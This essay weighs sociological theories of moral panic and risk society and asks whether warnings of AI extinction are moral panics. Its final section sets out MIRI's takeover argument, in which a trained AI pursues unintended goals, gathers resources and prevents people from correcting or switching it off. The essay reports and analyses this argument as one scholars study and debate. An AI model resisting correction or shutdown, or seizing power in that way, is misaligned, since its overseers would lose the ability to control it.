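# Threats to moral order and threats of physical harm in concern about AI

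## Moral panics and the risk society

Moral panic and risk society are two sociological accounts of public alarm. A moral panic is a wave of alarm, out of proportion to the danger, in which people treat a person, group or condition as a threat to their society's values. A risk society is one whose central conflicts are about hazards that its own industry and science produce. The idea of moral panic came from a study of youths fighting at English seaside resorts in the 1960s, and the idea of risk society came from West German arguments over nuclear power, pesticides and dying forests.

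Some people who doubt that AI could bring catastrophe call the warnings a moral panic, meaning that nobody need heed them. Whether this charge succeeds depends partly on what the warnings are about. A moral-order threat is an alleged danger to a group's values, norms, status or way of life. A physical-harm threat is an alleged danger to people's lives, health or material survival. Alarm over a youth cult seems to be about a moral-order threat, and a warning that AI could kill everyone seems to be about a physical-harm threat, though even the original youth-cult case was not that clear-cut.

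### The Mods and Rockers

Mods and Rockers were rival styles among mostly working-class British teenagers. Mods favoured scooters and smart clothes, while Rockers favoured motorbikes and leather. Over the Easter weekend of 1964 a crowd of young people, many of them from London, gathered at Clacton, a small resort on the east coast. It was the coldest Easter Sunday for eighty years. Shopkeepers had few customers, the young people were bored, and there was a rumour that some cafés and bars were refusing to serve them.

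The sociologist Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) describes what followed. Groups scuffled on the pavements and threw stones at each other. Some roared up and down on bikes and scooters, broke windows and wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. An unprepared police force arrested 97 people. Cohen took the disorder seriously, calling the two days "unpleasant, oppressive and sometimes frightening".

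On the Monday every national newspaper except *The Times* gave the story a leading report. The *Daily Telegraph*'s headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". There were more disturbances at Margate, Brighton and Bournemouth over Whitsun, the holiday weekend in May. The *Daily Express* wrote of a postcard scene "smeared" with "blood and violence". Together, press reports described affluent gangs riding out from London to attack holidaymakers and wreck towns. Cohen checked each part of this account against court records, local newspapers, interviews and his own observation.

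Cohen found little evidence for most of this. There were no structured gangs, and most of the young people had come by train or coach or had hitched. Of the 24 people the police charged at Clacton, only about a tenth faced charges involving violence, and one had obtained an ice cream on credit by fraud. At Margate the recorded violence amounted to little more than two stabbings and a man dropped onto a flower bed. Local authorities estimated the damage at £513 in Clacton, £400 in Brighton, £250 in Margate and £100 in Bournemouth. Cohen granted that court figures leave out much of the vandalism. Still, Brighton paid £2,000 in police overtime that Whitsun, about double its usual holiday bill and five times the estimated damage.

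The magistrates went further than the press. At Margate, George Simpson, a family doctor who chaired the bench, told the first defendant that he belonged to a horde of "long-haired, mentally unstable, petty little hoodlums, these sawdust Caesars". The 22-year-old, who had pleaded guilty to threatening behaviour, went to prison for three months. Of the 46 Margate sentences that Cohen tabulated, 36 were fines of £50 or £75, in a group whose take-home pay averaged about £11 a week. At Brighton the following Easter, the bench refused bail on principle. Two juveniles spent eleven days in Lewes Prison before it fined them £5 each for obstruction. Parliament, meanwhile, took up a Malicious Damage Bill, which one MP said the disturbances had provoked.

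Cohen drew a general pattern from this. A condition, episode, person or group emerges as "a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in a stereotyped form, and editors, bishops and politicians man "the moral barricades". Experts offer diagnoses and cures, and the authorities find new ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. The trouble then disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Some panics survive only in folklore, while others change the law or even a society's idea of itself. Cohen supplied a worked-out concept, but the phrase "moral panic" was already in use, as the online magazine UnHerd (2024) notes, and the historian Thomas Macaulay had mocked the British public's "periodical fits of morality" in 1831.

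A folk devil is a person or group that people treat as the embodiment of the threat, in Cohen's words a visible reminder "of what we should not be". The word "Mod" came to stand for delinquency, and then so did the scooter and the fur-collared anorak. Eventually police could treat a haircut as grounds for stopping someone. A moral entrepreneur, a term Cohen took from the sociologist Howard Becker, is someone who campaigns to have some conduct condemned or banned as wrong. At the resorts, moral entrepreneurs were often hoteliers and traders, who acted partly because they feared for the holiday trade.

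Moral and material concerns were therefore mixed from the start. Most of the statements Cohen collected stressed danger to life and, above all, to property. But the MP for Brighton Kemptown, who compared the town to one struck by an earthquake, said it was as if "all the conventions and values of life" had been flouted. He was alarmed by what the damage seemed to stand for, since a few hundred pounds' worth of broken deckchairs and windows cannot explain his words.

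### The tests for a moral panic

Cohen described a sequence. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, two sociologists writing in 1994, offered a checklist instead, and Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets out its five criteria:

- Concern: worry rises over the behaviour of some group and its consequences. Opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying give a measure of it.
- Hostility: people regard the group as an enemy of respectable society, and so make folk devils of its members.
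- Consensus: society as a whole, or a sizeable part of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's doing. The agreement need not be complete.
- Disproportionality: public concern exceeds what the objective harm would warrant. Inflated or invented statistics are one sign of this, and neglect of equal or greater harms is another.
- Volatility: the alarm erupts and subsides quickly, although the same issue may come back.

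The scare over the Mods and Rockers meets all five criteria. On consensus, for instance, fewer than 1% of the public statements Cohen gathered after Margate criticised the police, and only nine of the 65 people in his Brighton sample thought the police unfair or provocative. On volatility, he wrote that the public had almost forgotten both groups within about five years of the scare.

Disproportionality is the most important part of the concept of moral panic. Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that the whole concept "rests on" it, though scholars dispute how to measure the excess. Fear of physical harm can also count as a moral panic, as one of Critcher's examples shows. In the United States, the abduction and murder of a boy named Adam Walsh in 1981 strengthened a campaign about missing children, whose supporters claimed that 1.5 million children vanished or were abducted each year. Congress passed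 two laws. Attention declined from 1985 as journalists attacked the numbers. Critcher counts the episode as a moral panic in effect, even though the murder was real and parents feared for their children's lives.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thought that the checklist left out two things essential to Cohen's idea: a moral dimension, especially the soul-searching that goes with these episodes, and the sense that the conduct is a symptom of wider decay. Cohen had labelled the second theme "It's Not Only This". Commentators in 1964 grouped the Mods and Rockers with pregnant schoolgirls, marches for nuclear disarmament, long hair, contraceptives in slot machines and vandalised telephone kiosks.

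Garland found the same reasoning in the response to a run of fatal shootings of teenagers in London in 2007. Police figures showed gun crime falling, but Alan Duncan, an opposition politician, said that Britain needed to be "recivilised", citing binge drinking, asthma, poor foreign-language skills and a shortage of organ donors as evidence. Tony Blair, the prime minister, urged people not to overreact and said that the killings were "not a metaphor for the state of British society". Treating them as such a metaphor is what Garland meant by the symptomatic quality.

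Garland's additions narrow the concept considerably. Under the five criteria alone, an exaggerated fear of a purely physical danger can count as a moral panic if people blame someone for it. Garland also requires that the people who are afraid believe an established set of values or a cherished way of life is in jeopardy. People using different definitions can therefore agree on every fact about an alarm but disagree about whether it is a moral panic.

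Calling something a moral panic means that people have exaggerated its extent or significance, either in itself or compared with more serious problems, not that nothing happened, as Cohen explained in the introduction to his third edition (2002). Garland's examples range from satanic ritual abuse in 1990s Britain, which he considers wholly delusional, to street robbery and gun murders, which he does not consider trivial. Cohen also thought that some moral panics were good. He said so in a Vice interview, *Mods, Rockers, Folk Devils, Deviants*, and in the 2002 introduction he wrote of wanting to encourage something like a moral panic about mass atrocities, which the public found too easy to ignore.

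In ordinary argument, the phrase "moral panic" has lost most of these qualifications. Garland told the British Academy in March 2007 that a Google search for the phrase had returned 1,230,000 entries, and he described the phrase as a standard way to deflate an opponent's alarm. People use it this way when they apply it to AI.

### Hazards that industry makes

Cohen borrowed part of his framework from research on floods, hurricanes and other disasters, but he made clear that deviance differs from these because the reaction to it helps produce what people fear. At Clacton, the rivalry between Londoners and locals was sharper than the one between Mods and Rockers, which hardened later, partly because of the publicity. Press predictions of trouble at the next holiday also drew crowds who hoped to watch it.

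The German sociologist Ulrich Beck wrote about dangers that people have made themselves. Like the flood, these dangers do damage whether or not anyone is alarmed. His book appeared in German in 1986 and sold some 60,000 copies in five years. In the English translation, *Risk Society*, Beck (1992) described a society that was just emerging. He argued that industrial societies had fought mainly over the distribution of wealth. Once welfare states had eased hunger and want, people had less reason to put up with the side effects of growth, which were also becoming larger. Conflicts over who makes hazards, who suffers them and who may define them then joined the old conflicts over wealth. Beck dated the start of this change in West Germany to the early 1970s at the latest, and did not claim that it was complete.

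His opening chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, contrasts such hazards with older ones. The risks Columbus took were personal. The filth in medieval cities came from too little sanitation, and anyone could smell it. Modern hazards come from industrial production itself, and people cannot sense the typical ones, such as radioactivity or toxins in food. They know of them only through measurements, formulas and theories about causes. This makes science indispensable to any argument about the hazards, but it also makes them easy to exaggerate or play down, which gives scientists, lawyers and the mass media great power over what counts as a danger.

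Scott Lash and Brian Wynne, who introduced the English edition, describe a case in which experts needed science to assess a risk but misjudged it by relying on laboratory science alone. British farm workers complained that herbicides were making them ill. The government's Pesticides Advisory Committee consulted the laboratory literature and found no risk. When public objections forced it to look again, it repeated the finding but added that the herbicide had to be properly made and used in the correct conditions. The workers knew that those conditions were rarely met. Instructions went missing, protective clothing was inadequate, and spraying went ahead in the wrong weather.

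Much of the harm that concerned Beck had not happened yet, and he wrote that the centre of risk consciousness lies in the future. Some hazards would destroy so much that acting afterwards would be practically impossible, so people have to act on a forecast or not at all. They cannot run the checks that Cohen ran on Clacton, because he studied a weekend that was already over and could count the arrests and price the deckchairs.

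The theory's best-known claim is that a hazard reaches everyone, including the rich and those who produce it. Beck called the return of a hazard to its makers the boomerang effect. West German farmers, for example, used 143 kilograms of artificial fertiliser per hectare in 1951 and 378 in 1983, but yields rose much less steeply, and intensive farming was wearing out the soil the farmers depended on. The effect could also be financial, as when land prices fell near a planned power station. Nuclear war was the extreme case, because it would destroy the aggressor as well.

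Beck summarizes this on page 36 of the translation: "Reduced to a formula: poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic." He has just observed that households of every class drink from the same water pipes and breathe the same air, and he goes on to say that the spread of such risks makes social differences relative. A page earlier, however, he grants that wealth gathers at the top of society and risks at the bottom. Cheap housing stands near the factories, and people with money can buy some safety. The slogan describes a tendency that is strongest where people cannot escape the risk by private means. It was also theory rather than a finding, and Beck said in his preface that he was writing "without any methodological safeguards".

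Beck's account differs most from Cohen's study of the seaside towns in who the villain is. A moral panic needs a folk devil, preferably one with little power, whom respectable people can picture as unlike themselves. For Beck, the hazard comes from respectable industry, and "perpetrator and victim sooner or later become identical". The sociologist Sheldon Ungar later contrasted moral panics and the risk society in full.

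The warnings about AI that people most often call a moral panic concern three outcomes. Extinction means the death of every human, whether AI systems cause it or people cause it with the help of AI. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody can readily regain it. Disempowerment means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that gives them that influence.

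## Is there a firm line between moral and physical threats?

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar thought that research on moral panics had not kept up with what people feared. They still worried about delinquents and drug takers, but they had also begun to worry about reactor accidents, toxic chemicals, environmental damage and new diseases, and the questions Cohen had asked about Clacton did not suit these. Ungar's article *Moral panic versus the risk society* (2001) was the first to set out systematic differences between the two kinds of alarm. As Critcher summarises it, the old panics were local, seemed to have workable remedies and were often steered by somebody in authority, while the new anxieties were global, had no definitive solution and often began at the grassroots.

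Ungar argues that fears of physical catastrophe should not be classed as moral panics. He draws four contrasts between the two, which *Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) explains in detail and then tests on fears about the Internet. Some of the contrasts hold up better than others.

### Ungar's four contrasts

Ungar's best-known contrast is about blame. In a moral panic, people reaffirm their norms by punishing the folk devil who has broken them. In a risk society, according to Ungar, blame moves more like a roulette ball. Institutions and individuals pass it back and forth until it settles, often on the routine practices of a faceless corporate body. Beck had written of "hot potatoes" that can land on a large company or a government agency. In the British herbicide dispute, blame could fall on the farm workers' employers or on the advisory committee, neither of which fits the role of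 folk devil well.

The contrast between moral and physical threats helps sociologists decide what to study. When people blame a folk devil, sociologists can examine the values he has offended, and when people search at length for someone to blame, they can examine the ordinary workings of industry and government. But the contrast is a tendency with exceptions. Parents in the missing children campaign feared physical harm, yet the stranger who snatches a child is as clear a folk devil as the Mods were.

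Ungar's contrast about where claims start is weaker. He had in mind studies such as *Policing the Crisis* (1978), in which Stuart Hall and colleagues examined the British alarm over mugging in 1972 and 1973. Reporters depend on the police, the courts and ministers for news, so these officials, whom Hall and colleagues called primary definers, define the problem first. Newspapers then put the official view into their readers' language and present the reactions to officials as public opinion. Ungar argued that risk issues more often begin with residents, campaigners and social movements, who accuse the powerful. His example was nuclear power, where the public was hostile to the people who would otherwise have told it what to think.

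Other scholars of moral panics would not accept the first half of this. Goode and Ben-Yehuda considered three sources of moral panics: widespread public anxiety, manipulation by an elite, and campaigning by interest groups in the middle ranks of society. According to Critcher, they thought elites played a marginal role and traced the most effective panics to popular feeling combined with middle-class agitation. After the murder of Adam Walsh, for example, his parents became prominent activists. *Moral Panic and Social Theory* (Rohloff and Wright, 2010) adds that popular feeling alone is too simple an explanation, because somebody has to intensify and direct it. A moral panic can therefore start with the public, and a minister or chief scientist can be the first to announce a physical danger, so the origin of an alarm is weak evidence of what people are afraid of.

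It is also hard to establish where an alarm began. Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, recounts Ungar's complaint that researchers throughout the literature seldom had direct evidence of public involvement, such as boycotts, protests or vigilante groups. They relied instead on press coverage or new legislation, although journalists and legislators are several steps removed from the general public. Hier agreed that this described much of the research, but thought the criticism incomplete without a theory of how people take up what they read. Cavanagh adds that Ungar's picture of moral panics fits the British tradition, with its interest in elites, much better than the American one, so some of the difference he found may be between two schools of sociology.

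The third contrast is in what people argue about. In a moral panic, Ungar held, the alarm draws on a small stock of familiar moral threats, and experts and other powerful people vouch for it. In a dispute over risk, people argue about whether the danger is real, how large it is and whom it is likely to harm. Their claims contradict each other and may never be settled, and Ungar, in a passage that Garland quotes, called them "relatively intractable scientific claims". At Clacton, anyone could see that a window was broken, and people disagreed about what it meant, whereas in an argument about radiation they may disagree about whether anything has happened at all.

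The difference between moral and physical threats is real, but it is one of emphasis. The missing children campaign, for example, relied on a statistic that journalists could dispute. Cavanagh points out that people can argue about a problem's size and still treat it as an affront to their values. Exaggerated claims about the extent of a vice can also sound much like estimates of a hazard.

### Can anyone tell that a fear of the future is excessive?

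Ungar's last contrast matters most to whether a fear of catastrophe can count as a moral panic. Researchers can often judge whether a reaction was out of proportion by checking records of what has already happened, as Cohen did. Ungar argued that the question of proportion does not arise in the same way for risks, because they lie in the future.

Cavanagh separates two reasons for this. The first concerns knowledge, since nobody can check a claim about what has not yet happened. The second concerns existence, and here she takes from Beck the view that a risk is a passing state between trust and disaster that exists only through how people present and discuss it. On this view, there is no independent danger to measure the fear against.

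The argument from existence goes too far. A crack in a reactor vessel is there whether or not a newspaper has mentioned it, and herbicide can make a farm worker ill before any committee has met. People need science and public argument to find out about such things, but if the things existed only once people found out about them, the Pesticides Advisory Committee could not have been mistaken.

The argument from knowledge is better, though its strength varies from one hazard to another. Insurers can price the risk of house fires quite well because they have records of many past fires. No such record exists for wars between nuclear powers. People can still ask whether a forecast of such a war follows from its evidence, whether the forecaster has left out inconvenient facts, and whether the forecaster would accept the same reasoning about another danger. Asking these questions can expose a bad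 argument for a fear, but it cannot provide the numerical estimate that a count of past cases would have given.

Moral panics raise a similar problem. The criminologist Richard Sparks observed that anyone who calls a fear excessive assumes that some level of fear would have been right, and P. A. J. Waddington complained that Hall and colleagues had never explained what level of concern about mugging was right. Garland nearly reverses Ungar's contrast. In his view, a sociologist can be objective, or nearly so, in measuring how often people do something, how much damage they cause, or even the size of a risk. Moral judgements are harder to assess, because what looks like hysteria to an observer may seem to the participants a fitting response to evil.

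Garland's example is Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics. Jenkins began a study of child pornography on the Internet expecting to debunk the alarm. He found a great deal of it, much of it worse than he had imagined, and wrote a book to raise public concern. New facts changed his mind about the extent of the problem, but Garland thinks the case also shows how much analysts' own morals determine which alarms they call panics, since sociologists rarely use the term when they share the concern.

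Disproportion is therefore a matter of degree on both sides of Ungar's line, and it is hardest to judge when a hazard has no precedent. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's definition of a moral panic requires disproportion, so the label would be unproven for a fear of such a hazard. This does little to support the fear, which may be excessive even if nobody can show that it is.

### Disapproval and uncertainty

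In 2008, Garland distinguished moral panics, which involve "anxious disapproval of moral threats", from the threats of the risk society, which involve "fearful uncertainty about material hazards". His examples of material hazards were global warming, nuclear disaster and biological dangers. These endanger the health and welfare of a population, whereas a moral panic concerns the moral code of a particular group. *Botched Ebola Vaccine Trials in Ghana*, a study of media discourse, makes much the same distinction and adds that the catastrophes of the risk society may be irreversible.

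Garland's formula is more relevant here than Ungar's contrasts because it describes what an alarm is about. Three of Ungar's contrasts describe how an alarm unfolds: whom people blame, who speaks first and how the argument goes. However, Garland's formula also describes how people feel, and it ties each feeling to one kind of threat, disapproval to moral threats and uncertainty to material ones.

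Disapproval often goes with threats to moral order, and uncertainty with threats of physical harm, but not always. People are angry at a drunk driver because the car may hit a child, so their disapproval concerns a physical danger. Parents who leave a village for a city may not know whether their children will keep the family's religion, so their uncertainty concerns a way of life. In these cases, sorting fears by the feeling gives a different answer from sorting them by what is threatened.

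The terms moral-order threat and physical-harm threat classify a threat only by what it would harm. A rough test is whether the harm would still occur if the people who fear it came to hold different values. If the MP for Brighton Kemptown had cared nothing for the conventions of life, there would have been no injury to them, only repairs to pay for. An abducted child would still be missing regardless of what anyone valued.

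Sociologists have been uneasy about applying the idea of moral panic to physical threats. Cohen and his colleagues mostly studied minor delinquency, soft drugs and other conduct with few victims, and Garland describes their attitude as partly a call for tolerance. Hall and colleagues then applied the concept to mugging, or street robbery, which involved real violence and injury. Waddington disputed both their figures and their view of how people ought to respond to the victims. As recorded crime kept rising, Jock Young, possibly the first writer to use the phrase "moral panic" in print, led a group of left-wing criminologists who began to insist on taking crime seriously.

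Young's change of position suggests that arguing for more tolerance is a poor answer to people who have been robbed, even if it may be a good answer to people who dislike long hair. It does not prove that the mugging scare was proportionate. Anyone who calls a fear of physical harm a moral panic has to show that the harm is rare, slight or imaginary.

When Garland distinguished moral threats from physical ones, he warned that the distinction "can be overdrawn". Three objections support his warning to different degrees. The first is that people moralise risks, the second is that every judgement of risk already contains a moral view, and the third is that hazards do not affect everyone equally.

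### Risks that people moralise

Sean Hier replied to Ungar in *Risk and panic in late modernity* (2003). Ungar had written that the sites of anxiety were changing, and Hier argued that they were converging. According to Cavanagh, Hier rejected the idea that fears of risk have a rational basis and moral fears a communal one. He argued that the two kinds of knowledge mix, so people moralise risk. Critcher reports that Hier also thought moral panics were likely to become more common, rather than less common as Ungar had forecast, because the risk society heightens general anxiety as it spreads into everyday life.

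Hier's other writing explains how this could happen. In 2002 he proposed that moral panic is a form of moral regulation, meaning people's attempts to control conduct they consider immoral, through the law or by other means. Its traditional targets are drinking, sex and gambling. In a 2008 paper discussed by Rohloff and Wright, Hier argued that moral regulation is now expressed in terms of risk, harm and personal responsibility. For example, campaigners who once called drinking a sin now ask people to drink responsibly.

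Drink driving illustrates how a moral panic develops in Hier's account. Ordinarily, each person is expected to manage their own drinking, and the drunk driver could be anybody, someone each person must take care not to become. When some people visibly fail to follow this advice, the threat becomes specific, and the rest of society stops managing individual risks and acts together against the offenders. This reversal is the moral panic, which Hier regarded as fairly routine because people are always renegotiating what counts as responsible conduct.

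The COVID-19 pandemic is a large-scale example. A virus is plainly a physical hazard, but *Moral panic about “covidiots” in Canadian newspaper coverage of COVID-19* applied Cohen's idea to it, with "covidiots" as the folk devil. *On Folk Devils, Moral Panics and New Wave Public Health* finds the mechanism in Beck's own theory. When people know how to reduce their risks, doing so becomes a signal of virtue, and a person who fails to do so becomes a "dangerous outsider".

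AIDS is an older case. Critcher lists it among the seven main subjects of moral panic research, and British scholars have studied it with particular care. HIV was a deadly physical threat, but the early reaction also singled out gay men, and much of it was about how they lived. A person in 1985 might have feared infection, despised gay people, or both, and an observer could have found it difficult to tell which.

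These cases seriously weaken Ungar's scheme because they show that a physical hazard can have folk devils, but they do not undermine the distinction between physical and moral harm. Medicine can treat AIDS without changing prejudice against gay men, for example, and a change in attitudes does not cure anyone. The two elements have different causes and require different evidence, even when the same newspaper article contains both. Hier's argument shows that one fear can contain both elements, and that people who start with a hazard tend to look for a culprit.

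Critcher's discussion of binge drinking in Britain shows how moral and physical threats can be separated. To identify the kind of risk, a researcher has to ask who is in danger and from what. Young drinkers may be endangering themselves and the people who have to deal with them, or the danger may be more abstract, such as a risk to public order. The researcher would look at hospital admissions to study the first danger, and at people's beliefs about what a city centre should be like at midnight to study the second.

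Hier's broader theory, unlike his examples, is too inclusive. If moral panic is simply a heated moment in the ordinary regulation of conduct, almost any public worry will qualify. Rohloff and Wright report that Critcher raised this objection in 2009 and asked for a clearer account of which issues are likely to become moral panics. Hier also wanted analysts to stop judging whether a reaction was right or wrong. That restraint may help researchers, but it removes the term's usual force as a criticism. Someone who adopts his version can use "moral panic" to say that people have moralised a danger, but not to say whether they should worry less.

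### The ethics in a statement of risk

Beck also argued, under the heading "Implicit Ethics" in the opening chapter of *Risk Society*, that every statement of risk presupposes a view of how people wish to live. A chemist who finds pesticide in mothers' milk has measured a concentration. To call it a hazard, somebody has to identify industry as the cause and hold that the pesticide ought not to be there. Even a technical-looking statement of risk eventually raises the question of what people are prepared to accept. Beck thought that talk of catastrophe was in this sense a radical way of saying that people do not want a certain development.

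Suppose engineers all agree that the chance of a fatal accident at a power station is one in a million per year. Their estimate does not settle whether residents should accept that risk in return for cheap electricity, or whether the company may impose it on people who get none of the electricity. Beck was scathing about official limits on pollutants for a related reason. Such limits still allow people to be poisoned a little, and no measurement can show that this is acceptable.

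He was right, which rules out a simple division where science deals with physical threats and ethics with moral ones. But values play different roles in the two kinds of threat. In a moral-order threat, the values themselves are what people believe is in danger, whereas in a physical-harm threat, people use their values to judge that a death or an illness is bad and to decide how much they would give up to prevent it. Someone who fears lead in the water believes that children should not be brain-damaged, but the lead doesn't threaten that belief.

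How much the standard matters also depends on the harm. Reasonable people may weigh jobs, prices and health differently when choosing whether to allow five or ten parts per billion of a chemical, and their values decide the answer. Nearly every moral outlook condemns the death of a whole town, so the argument there is mostly about whether it will happen. Beck's ethics is implicit in both statements of risk, but it is likely to be what divides the two sides only in the chemical case.

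The line between moral and physical threats is hard to draw when the thing people want to preserve is itself a value. Beck asked what is human about humanity, and what is natural about nature, that people want to keep. A critic of gene editing may fear both that the edited children will fall ill and that parents will come to order their children's traits. The second fear may persist even if every child turns out healthy. The word "risk" covers both fears, and the critic may not have noticed that they differ, but a clinical trial could settle only the one about illness.

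Garland found a similar difficulty starting from physical dangers. Reactions to the hazards of the risk society typically begin with dangers to health and life, he wrote, but they often end by questioning the morality of particular ways of life. He thought that these reactions then differ from moral panics in little except the scale of the issue and the observer's moral attitude to it. Concern about climate change, for example, began with carbon dioxide and temperature, and many people now argue about whether it is wrong to fly or to eat beef.

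This is a persuasive description of where such alarms end up, but it overlooks how the parts of the argument depend on each other. Most of the case against flying rests on the claim about warming, and would fail if carbon dioxide turned out to be harmless. The complaints about young people in 1964 did not depend on the disorder at Clacton in this way. Commentators who objected to long hair and contraceptive machines would have objected to them in a quiet year. A fair way to find out whether the moral complaint or the hazard came first is therefore to ask whether the complaint would survive if the hazard were refuted. This test also allows that some people seized on a real hazard because they already disliked the conduct.

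Beck's and Garland's arguments together show that all fears involve values, so the line cannot depend on whether a fear involves them. Distinguishing danger to values from danger to bodies is compatible with both arguments, though the distinction blurs somewhat where people regard the body or nature as a value in its own right.

### Who breathes the smog

The third objection is that hazards do not harm everyone equally. Beck's claim that hazards reach everyone supports the distinction between moral and physical threats, because if the rich and the producers of a hazard are exposed too, alarm about it is not easily explained as respectable people's alarm about outsiders. But Beck had conceded that risks are concentrated among people at the bottom of society, and his critics emphasized this much more than he had.

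Earlier critics had replied to Beck that class still mattered. In *Risk society and the distribution of bads* (2013), the sociologist Dean Curran argued that on Beck's own premises it should matter more and more. According to Curran, Beck reached the opposite conclusion by treating every risk as a catastrophe, with total and incalculable damage. Money is no use against that kind of danger. Most risks, though, vary in how much damage they do, and people can estimate some of them well enough to avoid them.

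When some risks are worse than others, wealthier people can pay to avoid the worst ones. Relative wealth matters because there are only so many safe places to live. If a river floods more often, houses on the hill become more expensive, and families who are outbid live by the river. They may be no poorer than before and still be in more danger. The more hazards a society produces, the more differences in relative wealth affect how long and how well people live. Curran accepted that modern societies produce growing risks but reached the opposite of Beck's conclusion about class.

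Beck replied in the same journal that year, in a paper whose title calls class "too soft a category" for the explosiveness of inequality in the twenty-first century. He complained that Curran had looked only at risks to individuals and their life chances. In his view, this left out both systemic risk, which involves the state, science, companies, the law and the mass media, and how individual and systemic risks depend on each other.

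The reply identifies a gap in the argument but doesn't answer it. A family on the hill depends on insurers, hospitals and the electricity grid, and a failure of any of these could harm the family however well it had chosen its house. But a family with savings will usually manage longer without them. Beck's position is strongest for hazards that would leave no safe place to buy, but these are few, and Curran's is strongest for the rest.

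The evidence on pollution mostly favours Curran. In 1987 the United Church of Christ, an American Protestant denomination, published *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, which found that race predicted the location of commercial hazardous waste facilities better than any other factor tested. The report became a founding document of the environmental justice movement, which campaigns against the unequal distribution of environmental harm. Smog, Beck's own example, is also unequally distributed.

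Jbaily and colleagues, in *Air pollution exposure disparities across US population and income groups* (2022), combined census data with estimates of fine-particle pollution for about 32,000 American zip code areas. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. In 2016 the average concentration was 13.7% higher for the Black population than for the white population. Low-income areas had higher levels than high-income areas in every year from 2004 to 2016. The study could not establish what caused the differences.

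A gap of 13.7% is much smaller than the wealth gap between the same groups, and nobody in the data had perfectly clean air. Beck was therefore partly right, because smog is spread more evenly than wealth. His claim that the people who create a hazard become its victims has less support. A 2019 study of the United States by Tessum and colleagues compared the particle pollution each group breathed with the pollution its spending on goods and services caused. Non-Hispanic white Americans breathed about 17% less than they caused, while Black Americans breathed 56% more and Hispanic Americans 63% more.

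Universal exposure therefore does not describe modern hazards in general, and it cannot be used to identify physical threats. The distinction between physical and moral threats does not depend on it. Particles inflame the lungs of whoever inhales them, and lead would be just as poisonous if only poor children swallowed it. Of the three objections, this one weakens the distinction least, though it is the most damaging to Beck's theory.

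The environmental justice movement shows another way that moral and physical concerns become mixed. It makes a physical claim, that certain people are breathing more poison, and a moral claim, that this is unfair. An official could refute the physical claim with better measurements, but the complaint about fairness would need a different answer. Calling the residents' alarm a moral panic would not address either claim.

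Extinction is the only hazard that by definition harms everyone. Loss of control and disempowerment would not necessarily harm everyone, so anyone who warns about either has to explain who would be harmed and how.

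## What warnings of extinction and loss of control describe

Three questions help to sort any warning by what it describes:

- Damage: what is damaged if the warning is true?
- Values: would the damage still count as harm to someone who rejects the speaker's values?
- Exposure: who is exposed?

Answering the questions means supposing that a warning is true to see what it describes, so a mistaken warning can describe physical harm as clearly as a correct one. The question about values separates threats to moral order from threats of physical harm. The question about exposure cannot do this, but it shows whether the people giving a warning count themselves among the victims.

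### One sentence from May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award for computer science, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

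The harm this warning describes is death. The signatories compared AI with two things that kill people in large numbers, and did not mention jobs, truth, childhood or dignity. Recognizing this harm depends little on a person's values, since someone who dislikes technology companies, religion or liberal democracy will still count being killed as a harm. Extinction would also kill the signatories, their investors and their critics.

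One part of the sentence, "should be a global priority", is a value judgement, and someone could accept that the risk is real but put malaria first. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark in 2023, thought the risk was low and also objected to the word "priority". He argued that money and attention are finite, and that AI was already spreading bias, extending surveillance and displacing workers. This second objection is about what to do, and it doesn't turn extinction from a threat of physical harm into a threat to moral order.

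The signatories did not explain how AI would cause extinction, so people who disagreed about this could all sign. The centre wrote in a preamble that it kept the statement short because concerns about the most severe risks can be difficult to voice, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) includes parts of the preamble.

Its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed several routes, including people using AI to create biological weapons, according to Bova (2023) in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*. Here AI would make it easier for people to kill. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, treats this kind of danger as the fundamental one. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. Michael Nielsen thinks it would confer enormous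 power and lower the barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not it escaped human control. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible.

A plague designed with AI would cause physical harm like any other plague, but it might not reach everyone. A disease that spreads from person to person might miss people in isolated places and those who could afford to isolate themselves. A warning about weapons of this kind is therefore clearly a warning of mass death, but it needs a further argument to become a warning of extinction.

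### From a training run to extinction

A rogue AI is at the centre of the best-known argument for extinction. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. An essay from the same year, MIRI's *The Problem*, gives the argument in a form short enough to follow link by link:

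1. Companies build AI that can do whatever people can do, and progress continues past that point. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AI systems can help to design better AI systems.
2. The resulting system pursues goals. In MIRI's sense this requires no feelings or desires, only that the system persistently steers events towards some outcome, as the chess program Stockfish steers every game towards a win. Companies train for this because long and difficult tasks depend on it.
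3. The goals differ from those the developers intended. Developers grow a neural network through training, without designing its inner workings. They can reward what it does, but have no reliable way to put a particular goal inside it or to check which goal is there.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. A system that steers well towards its goal will therefore tend to acquire resources and prevent people from correcting it or switching it off.
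5. People lose the resulting conflict. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Their inventions would give them the kind of advantage that a modern army would have over an eleventh-century one.
6. Everyone dies.

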